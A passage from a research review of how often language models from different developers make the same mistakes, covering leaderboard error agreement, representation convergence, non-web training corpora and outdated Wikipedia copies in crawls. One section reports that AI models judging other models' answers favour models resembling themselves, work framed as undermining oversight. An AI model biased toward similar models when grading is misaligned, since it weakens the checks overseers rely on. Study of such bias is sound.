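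This fits with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models become more alike. Larger models disagree less in total, but a greater share of their remaining error is specific to the run. If the trend continues, a separately trained model could become a better check on another model's mistakes. The estimate of shared error depends on E, which is uncertain, but the researchers found the same trend in all six model families they analysed. Pooling is also an inefficient way to reduce error, since in most of their comparisons one larger model predicted text better than two or three smaller ones with the same total number of weights.

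The refusal experiment did not show a similar trend. For separate runs on DCLM-Baseline, the correlation was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. It should have fallen if refusals became more independent as models grew, but this range of sizes is too narrow to conclude much about models hundreds of times larger.

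## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

The 150 models in the refusal experiment were small and closely related, while the models people use can differ in data, design and post-training all at once. To measure how often these models make the same mistakes, researchers compare their answers to the same questions, mostly using public leaderboards that record each model's individual answers.

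### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For every pair of models, it calculates error agreement, which is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

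Chance agreement is a third on HELM, whose questions have four options. The Hugging Face questions have between three and ten, so the researchers averaged over them:

chance agreement = Σ pₖ ÷ (k − 1)

Here pₖ is the share of questions with k options. Since most have ten, chance agreement is only 0.127.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
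| Error agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average error agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Many of these models do not come from separate pretraining runs. The researchers built the Hugging Face set from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, keeping those from major developers and up to five from each individual who had fine-tuned someone else's model. HELM includes several versions of some companies' models.

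A few pairs agreed almost completely. Two Meta models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because Meta apparently built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of such questions, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Training on similar web pages could hardly produce such a close match. The models may have a common origin that neither company has disclosed, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error.

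### What a shared company or architecture explains

To find out which pairs agree more, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression. Leaving out some smaller terms, the result for Hugging Face was:

error agreement ≈ 0.398 + 0.066 (if same company) + 0.076 (if same architecture) + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂

The values a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. HELM has no architecture term because developers often keep that information secret. The two regressions predict these levels of agreement:

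| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different company and architecture | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average accuracy, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 0.54 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation above average, different company | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| One above average and one below, different company | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On Hugging Face, agreement between two models that share neither a company nor an architecture is 0.27 above chance, and sharing both adds only 0.14. On HELM, agreement depends far more on the models' accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Using models from two companies therefore removes only a small part of the agreement, especially if both models are accurate.

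The regression can't show how much of the remaining agreement comes from shared text, because it has no variable for the training corpus. A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base model, so the architecture coefficient probably includes the effect of sharing a base model. The coefficient is also probably less certain than its reported standard error of 0.001 suggests, since each of the 349 models appears in 348 of the pairs.

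Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For the résumés that people had also rated, the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies, and sharing a company made no clear difference. This figure may overstate how alike the models' errors are, because if the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, all the models will appear to overrate it.

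Such agreement could leave more applicants without any interviews. In a simulation based on these ratings, each of twenty firms was randomly assigned a model and interviewed the quarter of applicants whom it rated highest. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable for the job.

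### A measure that includes confidence

Error agreement doesn't account for questions that only one model gets wrong, or for the probabilities that models assign to their answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA (κₚ), which accounts for both.

The formula is the same as for Cohen's κ, but observed and chance agreement are defined differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples an option from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

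For example, suppose two models have accuracies of 80% and 70% on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.70, κₚ is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

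Growing confidence could explain some of this trend. If two identical models both assign 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question, κₚ is 0, because their random picks would match only half the time. More accurate models are often surer of their answers, which raises κₚ. But the trend was similar when the researchers counted only each model's top answer, so confidence is not the whole explanation.

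They also tested whether a different architecture makes models less alike. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3 family includes both a transformer and a Mamba model, and the researchers compared each with transformers from Meta and Mistral:

| Pair of models | κₚ, base models | κₚ, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
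| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, since the two Falcon3 models, a Mamba model and a transformer, are fairly similar to each other. But the table can also be read as evidence that architecture matters, because the Mamba model is less than half as similar to the Meta and Mistral models as the Falcon3 transformer is. One Mamba model is too few to settle this, and the two Falcon3 models may differ in their training as well as their architecture.

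The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-form answers to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. All nine favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

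### Questions that every model gets wrong

Comparing models two at a time doesn't show how often all the models in a larger group fail on the same item. Toups and colleagues used data from 2020 to 2022 to study groups of three commercial systems for tasks such as recognising spoken commands. The number of items that all three systems got wrong was often about half the number that the most accurate one got wrong.

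These shared failures were also slow to disappear. When one system improved, only 10% of the items it newly got right were items both competitors had failed, although such items made up 27% of those it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's sentiment analysis system corrected 303 mistakes on one benchmark, none of them on texts that both competitors had misjudged.

Chen measured the all-wrong rate (β) for much newer language models. The full set has 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. Not every test used all of them:

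| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Hardest level of the MATH benchmark | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond science questions, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3%) |

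The two GPQA-Diamond rows show how much the format matters, because the free-response test uses questions from the multiple-choice test without the options. If 18 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide that no model knows the answer. Five language models graded the free responses by majority vote. The number of questions that every tested model failed ranged from 3 to 19, depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

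Chen then checked whether the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted the 17 shared failures on MATH-500. Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each question and fails if the score falls below a threshold. Chen fitted the correlation between each pair's hidden scores to match how often those two models failed together, and then simulated all 67 models. They all failed on 2.3% of the simulated questions, or about 8 of the 330. A simpler version with a single correlation was accurate for two models but underestimated β by a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Some questions seem to make all the models fail together more often than the pairwise correlations predict.

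The size of this excess is uncertain because there are so few questions, and some of the 17 may not be real failures. The best model answered 83.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, well below the 97% that DeepSeek reported for R1 in early 2025. Chen left out dedicated reasoning models, which may explain part of the gap. But an automatic grader can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and it would do so for all the models.

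### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts didn't include them. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

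The models could have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were very confident and right. The average correlation hardly changed, rising from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

That conclusion is too strong, because the method produces high correlations even for unrelated forecasters. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. If two equally good forecasters have nothing else in common, the correlation between their errors is:

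r = S ÷ (S + v), where S = π(1 − π)(1 − d)²

Here π is the share of events that happened, d is the average forecast for those events minus the average forecast for the others, and v is the variance of the forecasts around these two averages.

Suppose that 40% of the events happened, and that forecasts averaged 0.65 for those events and 0.35 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.2. These forecasters would have about the same accuracy and tendency to overestimate as Claude had in the study, and r would be 0.75. If the standard deviation were 0.3 but accuracy and bias stayed the same, r would be about 0.4. So a large part of the reported 0.77 may come from the outcomes rather than any similarity between the models.

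All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible reasons, but the study can't distinguish between them.

### Metaphors about time

Models may respond in similar ways even to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

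Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. A sculptor and a pickpocket were each more common than the weaver. In answers shared by the original team, which came from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. The models converged on a single dominant image, with many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

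Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured similarity. The study turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. For comparison, it used answers to different prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the new baseline doesn't account for all of the similarity.

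Neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than different people's answers were. However, giving similar creative answers doesn't mean that two models would miss the same bug.

### Skill, difficulty and answer letters

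If models lack particular pieces of knowledge, each model should get questions that depend on the same piece right or wrong together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for such groups of questions in 24 models' answers to 500 MMLU questions and found little sign of them.

The baseline was a standard model from educational testing, in which each language model has a single level of skill:

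P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here, s is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ali simulated answers from this formula and from versions that allow for guessing, then checked whether the real answers contained stronger patterns than the simulated ones.

The strongest extra pattern involved the letter of the correct answer. Each model saw every question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the correct answer moved from B to C, the models' results on that question became more like their results on other questions whose answer was C. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, caused much of this pattern because it chose A in 81% of its replies to the original versions.

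Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. The remaining effect was barely detectable, and it disappeared when the analysis included only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

This is evidence against large clusters of related questions that some models fail and others don't. It is weaker evidence against shared gaps in general, because if every corpus lacks a fact, the formula will count questions about it as difficult. The test also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers to the same question. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

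Letter preferences could also have raised the error agreement that Kim and colleagues found. Two models that both choose A when they don't know the answer will make the same mistake whenever A is wrong, even if they share no misconception. The study did not rotate the options, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How much a different model helps

Models from different developers fail more independently than repeated attempts by one model. Chen compared repeated answers from a single model with answers from six models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The pairwise error correlation (ρ) was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models.

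Using a model from a different developer makes much less difference when compared with using another model from the same family. In a group of 15 models, ρ averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of mostly easy benchmarks. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Less correlated errors do not always make voting worthwhile. With three answers per vote, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the single model voting with itself. But when Chen formed every possible group of three from the 15 models, regardless of accuracy, majority voting on MMLU-Pro was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member alone. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one that was right.

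Tieman and Markou tried to select better combinations without using any benchmark answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compress together:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of responses x and y together. If the two share many phrases, the second adds little to the compressed size and the distance is small. The researchers recalculated the distance after shuffling the bytes within each response, and removed the part that length and the mix of characters could explain.

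On ten benchmarks, more distant pairs of models gave the same wrong answer less often, even after adjustments for accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 with a better measure of meaning.

From the 501,942 possible groups of five models, Tieman and Markou then chose the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally capable groups under majority voting:

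| Result per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, so models differ in ways that people can detect in advance and use. But the number of questions that all five models failed fell by only 0.39 per 100, so most of the improvement came from breaking up majorities that agreed on a wrong answer. The researchers suspect the benefit is small because training data, architectures and methods have converged, but they did not test this.

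### Other reasons for shared mistakes

Two models with no shared training could still have an error agreement of 0.60 on four-option questions, because test writers try to make some wrong options plausible. Suppose that when a model errs, it chooses the most tempting option 75% of the time, the next 15% and the last 10%. If two models both err and choose independently, they would pick the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.60, the HELM average.

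Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explained their results by sorting questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every difficulty level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. The test doesn't rule out tempting wrong options as an explanation, because equally hard questions can differ in how tempting one wrong option is.

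Human experts can also make the same mistakes as one another, without having learned from a web crawl. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin conditions, and the dermatologists' results were even more uniform than the models'. The images may have been inherently hard, but the dermatologists' similar training could also explain this.

Wrong answer keys are a particular problem for the claim that better models agree more, because they alone could make agreement on errors rise steeply with accuracy. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test, and that models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. Two models that each know 60% of the answers would give the same answer on 36% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. For two models that each know 90%, the figure would be 73%,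 because both gave the true answer on most of those questions.

They can't explain everything, though. Chen kept only programming problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader, and all 18 models still failed on 5 of the 63.

Similar post-training may better explain part of the agreement. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. In their architecture test, the Falcon3 transformer was four to seven times as similar to the Meta and Mistral models after instruction tuning as before. Developers may use similar instruction data, but some of the increase could come from tuned models being more confident.

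Leaked benchmarks would mainly affect ρ. If two models have memorised some of the same answers, they will both get those questions right and will more often both fail on the rest. Leaks should have less effect on error agreement, which counts only questions that both models get wrong, unless a popular wrong answer has spread along with the questions.

Models that learn from each other's outputs could inherit specific mistakes, but none of these comparisons measured how much that happens. The Hugging Face regression includes each model's generation, which had almost no effect after controlling for accuracy. If copying had become much more common over time, newer models would probably agree more than older ones of the same accuracy. But copying may also have helped make newer models more accurate, and the regression would then attribute that effect of copying to accuracy.

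It is still uncertain how much shared training data and architectures contribute to these correlated errors. The gap in ρ between models of the same family and models of different families was at most 0.07, about an eighth of the correlation within families, so features shared only within a family seem to add little. The remaining 0.46 includes the effects of everything common to the whole industry, such as web text, the transformer architecture and errors in answer keys. Nearly all the models in these studies probably trained on much the same public web text, so there is no comparison group trained without it.

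## Whether models would become alike without shared data

Models trained on entirely separate text might still end up much like web-trained ones, because they would have to predict text about the same world. In that case, a different corpus would do little to make their failures independent. Several architectures share learning phases, which is consistent with this idea, but those models had learned mostly from web text.

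### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of the argument. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input, such as a sentence or a picture. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with text and photographs corresponding to the shadows.

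The researchers propose three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to do more has fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks can get closer to it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

All three could apply to models with separate corpora, but only if both corpora favour the same representation. A mathematical argument in the paper makes this condition clearer. It concerns networks that learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together. In an idealised world, the similarity that such a network learns for observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

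PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If "radiator" and "valve" each occur in 1% of passages, and together in 0.2%, their PMI is ln 20, or about 3. In the idealised world, every event corresponds to exactly one photograph and one description, so things occur together equally often in photographs and in text, and both networks learn the same similarities.

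Real data don't meet this condition. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to express in a picture. Corpora also differ in how often they mention things together. By this argument, two samples of the modern web should produce similar models even if they share no documents. There is less reason to expect the same of a web crawl and a collection of nineteenth-century newspapers.

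### Comparing two models' representations

The individual numbers in two models' representations have no fixed correspondence, so researchers compare which inputs each model treats as similar. Huh and colleagues find each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many are the same:

alignment = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

Here is an invented example with six words and k = 2:

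| Word | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| radiator | valve, boiler | valve, boiler | 2 |
| valve | radiator, boiler | radiator, river | 1 |
| boiler | radiator, valve | radiator, boat | 1 |
| river | boat, bank | boat, bank | 2 |
| bank | river, boat | river, boat | 2 |
| boat | river, bank | river, boiler | 1 |

The models share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the alignment is 0.75. Two unrelated models would score 0.4 on average, calculated as k ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of items.

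The main experiment gave language models the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images, gave vision models the images themselves, and compared the models' neighbours with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. This is relevant to shared data because a model trained only on text and one trained only on images have almost no training data in common.

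However, the alignment reached only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same. By chance, it would be only about 0.01 for one pair of layers. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 means poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise. They also say that some convergence could come from developers' habits and from hardware that favours certain designs.

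### Disputes about the measurements

Some measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the networks' width and depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated representations, the expected score grows with the length of the vectors (the network's width) relative to the number of items, and this ratio was as high as 8 in the image and caption experiment. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers.

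To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They counted as similarity only the part of a score above what shuffled data usually produce. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly place the same items close to each other, but found little evidence that their representations converge as a whole.

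This conclusion may understate overall convergence. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so the question remains open.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the agreement on neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They found that the measure captures coarse structure when it uses only 1,024 items. In a sample that small, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a radiator might be other household objects. In a sample of millions, they would be other radiators, and models would have to agree on much finer distinctions. Alignment collapsed as they added items, unless they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion. They also found that alignment stopped rising with language ability among recent models.

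Other researchers are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to. The disagreement is partly about how much similarity counts as convergence. Fine distinctions probably matter more than coarse ones for whether models' errors are independent, because two models that both group radiators with boilers can still give different instructions for bleeding a radiator.

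### Evidence from inside language models

Translating one embedding model's vectors into another's normally requires examples of the same text embedded by both models. Jha and colleagues (2025) did it without such pairs, and *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) cites this as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Translation without pairs can work if the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape, because a program can then line up the shapes without a list of which points correspond. But embedding models usually start from language models trained on web text or Wikipedia, so the similar shape could come from similar training data.

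Researchers have also compared models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Lan and colleagues (2024) found substantial similarities between the features of different language models, but their comparisons included Pythia models, which all learned from the Pile. The method is also somewhat unreliable for this purpose, because Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features. If a feature seems to be missing from a second model, the autoencoder may simply have failed to find it.

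*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, October 2026) made a much larger comparison, of 67 open models on 850 documents. It measured how much attention each token in a document receives, averaged over all positions and attention heads, with more weight on heads that write larger vectors. This gives a profile of the words that a model draws on most. The paper correlated these profiles after removing the effect of a word's position in the document.

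| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.968 |
| Same family, different size | 0.889 |
| Pythia runs of the same size with different seeds | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 0.788 |
| Different developer and data | 0.755 |
| Any two models, on different documents | 0.014 |

The correlation between one model and the average of the other 66 was 0.867. Even a change of seed alters the profile, so a realistic ceiling is below 1. For ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights, the correlation between one run and the average of the other nine was 0.942. The agreement between models from different developers is therefore fairly close to that between runs of a single recipe.

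Much of this agreement doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. Among Pythia models, a simpler version of the measure gave 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the researchers shuffled the words and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled passages covered fewer characters, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Simple word properties, such as frequency and grammatical role, also predicted part of the common profile.

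Maiorca and colleagues attribute the agreement to the task of predicting text. They prove that if two models make similar predictions, and a few technical conditions hold, the models' outputs must depend on the input words in similar ways. A Pythia model's profile barely resembled other models' profiles until it could predict text better than a program based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. After that, agreement rose to 0.84. Mamba models have no attention, but the words that most influenced their predictions matched the common profile nearly as well as a transformer's did (0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50).

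Shared data could still explain why the predictions are similar in the first place. The test documents came from the Pile, which was training data for several of the models, and models said to have different training data may still have used the same crawl. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable for current large models, and that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web text.

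The census also shows that internal similarity can reveal little about errors. The ten Pythia runs with almost identical attention profiles differ only in their seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tested runs of this kind on multiple-choice questions and found only moderate agreement between their answers, with a κ of about 0.5.

### Models with little or no text in common

Researchers can separate the effect of data from that of the task by controlling how much training data two models share. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this with image networks and small language models in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. For the language models, they divided the works of Shakespeare or a collection of simple stories into 80 blocks and varied how many blocks two models shared. Models that shared more blocks were more similar, so sharing exactly the same text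 matters, at least for models this small.

The training task also affected how similar networks became. In another experiment, pairs of image networks learned from identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. One network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the more alike the networks' representations became. Nearly all language models start with the same task, next-token prediction, which could make them similar even with separate data.

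Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing whether models would become alike without shared data, by comparing models that had each learned a different language. Their main experiments used Goldfish, a family of small models with the same architecture but separate vocabularies and corpora. They checked the non-English corpora for nine languages and found at most 0.1% English. They gave translations of the same sentences to every pair of models and compared the representations with CKA. The average score was 0.76 for matching sentences and 0.18 when they shuffled the sentence pairs.

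Similarity also increased as training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and was higher for related languages. On one set of sentences, it was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, gave similar results. Each had more than a billion weights, and their average score was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled pairs. Width can't explain this gap, because it would raise both scores, and depth can't either, because the researchers always compared the final layers.

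They also tested whether one model could use another's representations. A single rotation, fitted to translated sentences, converted one model's vectors into the other's well enough to find the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. They then ran the English model on a sentence such as "The capital of France is", rotated its vectors for "France" and inserted them into the German model while it processed a sentence about another country. In 85% of cases, this made "Paris" more likely in the German model's answer. Vectors from the German model had that effect 98% of the time, and random vectors about half the time.

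This is good evidence that models can learn very similar representations of common facts without training on the same documents. The corpora were not fully independent, since they described the same world and may have included translations of the same articles. The facts tested were also easy, such as capital cities, so the results provide little evidence about obscure facts or about misconceptions that are common in one language and rare in another.

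The Platonic hypothesis, even if right, doesn't imply that models will make the same mistakes. A network that converged on an accurate model of reality would make fewer mistakes. Huh and colleagues suggest that false statements should become rarer as models grow, provided the training data are diverse and complete enough. If the data are incomplete, larger models could end up with the same gaps. Training on different text would then help only if that text filled some of the gaps.

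### Corpora that avoid ordinary web text

Some developers have built large corpora mostly from other sources, usually for copyright reasons rather than to make models fail differently. The largest is *Common Corpus*, from the French company PleIAs, with about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain or openly licensed text. Its six collections cover government, culture, science, web, code and structured data. The government collection has over 407 billion tokens, including laws and more than a million financial PDFs. The culture collection includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive, and much of its text is from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each.

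*Common Corpus* shares less than 2% of pages within FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and less than 1% of the domain names. Even where both cover the same website, the text can differ. For example, a web crawl often contains only the abstract of a scientific paper, while PleIAs collected the full PDF. But as with other corpora, low overlap is only weak evidence that the information differs.

The Common Pile has about a trillion tokens, almost all in English, from sources such as research papers, code, books and government documents. It overlaps more with other corpora because one of its sources is a selection of Common Crawl pages with Creative Commons licences.

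Models trained on either corpus perform reasonably well for their size. PleIAs trained two small models on *Common Corpus* and found them comparable to other multilingual models of similar size. *The Common Pile* describes two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. Overall, they were competitive with Meta's LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, which were trained with similar amounts of compute. Comma was relatively strong on tests of academic knowledge and code but weaker on HellaSwag, which tests reasoning about everyday situations. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu have a similar weakness compared with those trained on C4. In both cases, the likely reason is a shortage of informal writing in the training data.

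These results don't show that a developer could build a leading model this way. *Common Corpus* reports that recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Repeating text can make up some of the difference, but models learn less from it after about four passes, and four passes through Common Corpus would total only 8 trillion tokens.

Preparing the text also takes more work than downloading a crawl. Software that reads scanned books makes many errors, so PleIAs built tools to correct them. It had to filter toxic passages out of historical texts and check the copyright status of works that no library or archive had confirmed were in the public domain. A model trained mainly on such sources may know less about recent events and popular culture, unless its developer adds newer text.

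Comparing a Comma model's answers with a web-trained model's, question by question, would show whether Comma models are useful as a second opinion, which benchmark averages can't. The comparison should preferably include a second web-trained model of similar accuracy as a control. If separate text makes failures more independent, the pairwise error correlation (ρ) between Comma and LLaMA 7B should be clearly lower than between the two web-trained models. If it were about the same, the difficulty of the questions or the similar architecture would better explain the shared failures.

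## How a flaw in shared text can reach many models

Researchers can also study shared failures by following a single flaw in web text and checking which models end up with it. To reach a model, the flaw has to be in the crawl, get past the developer's filters, affect what the model learns and survive post-training. Outdated encyclopedia articles are a harmless example of such a flaw.

### Old copies of Wikipedia

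Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether models' knowledge of Wikipedia is as recent as those dates suggest. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff, because the model best predicts the versions from that month.

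Models trained on the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's corpus includes a copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia from mid-2019. That corpus also includes C4, which was built from an April 2019 crawl. LLaMA and OLMo were trained partly on C4 too, and it pulled their effective cutoffs back towards April 2019 as well.

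Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 contains article versions from as early as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text that Cheng and colleagues found in RedPajama's corpus predates 2023. Deduplication had missed many of the copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Blocking Wikipedia doesn't keep its articles out either. RefinedWeb's developers excluded the site, but a Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

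So several developers ended up with the same flaw. If a town elected a new mayor in 2021, their models might all name the old one. But the study measured perplexity, not answers, and a model that has seen both names may still give the right one. Developers can also counteract the old copies. The Pile's developers included their own copy of Wikipedia three times, and when deduplication removed the repeats, the effective cutoff became earlier.

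### From a page to a corpus

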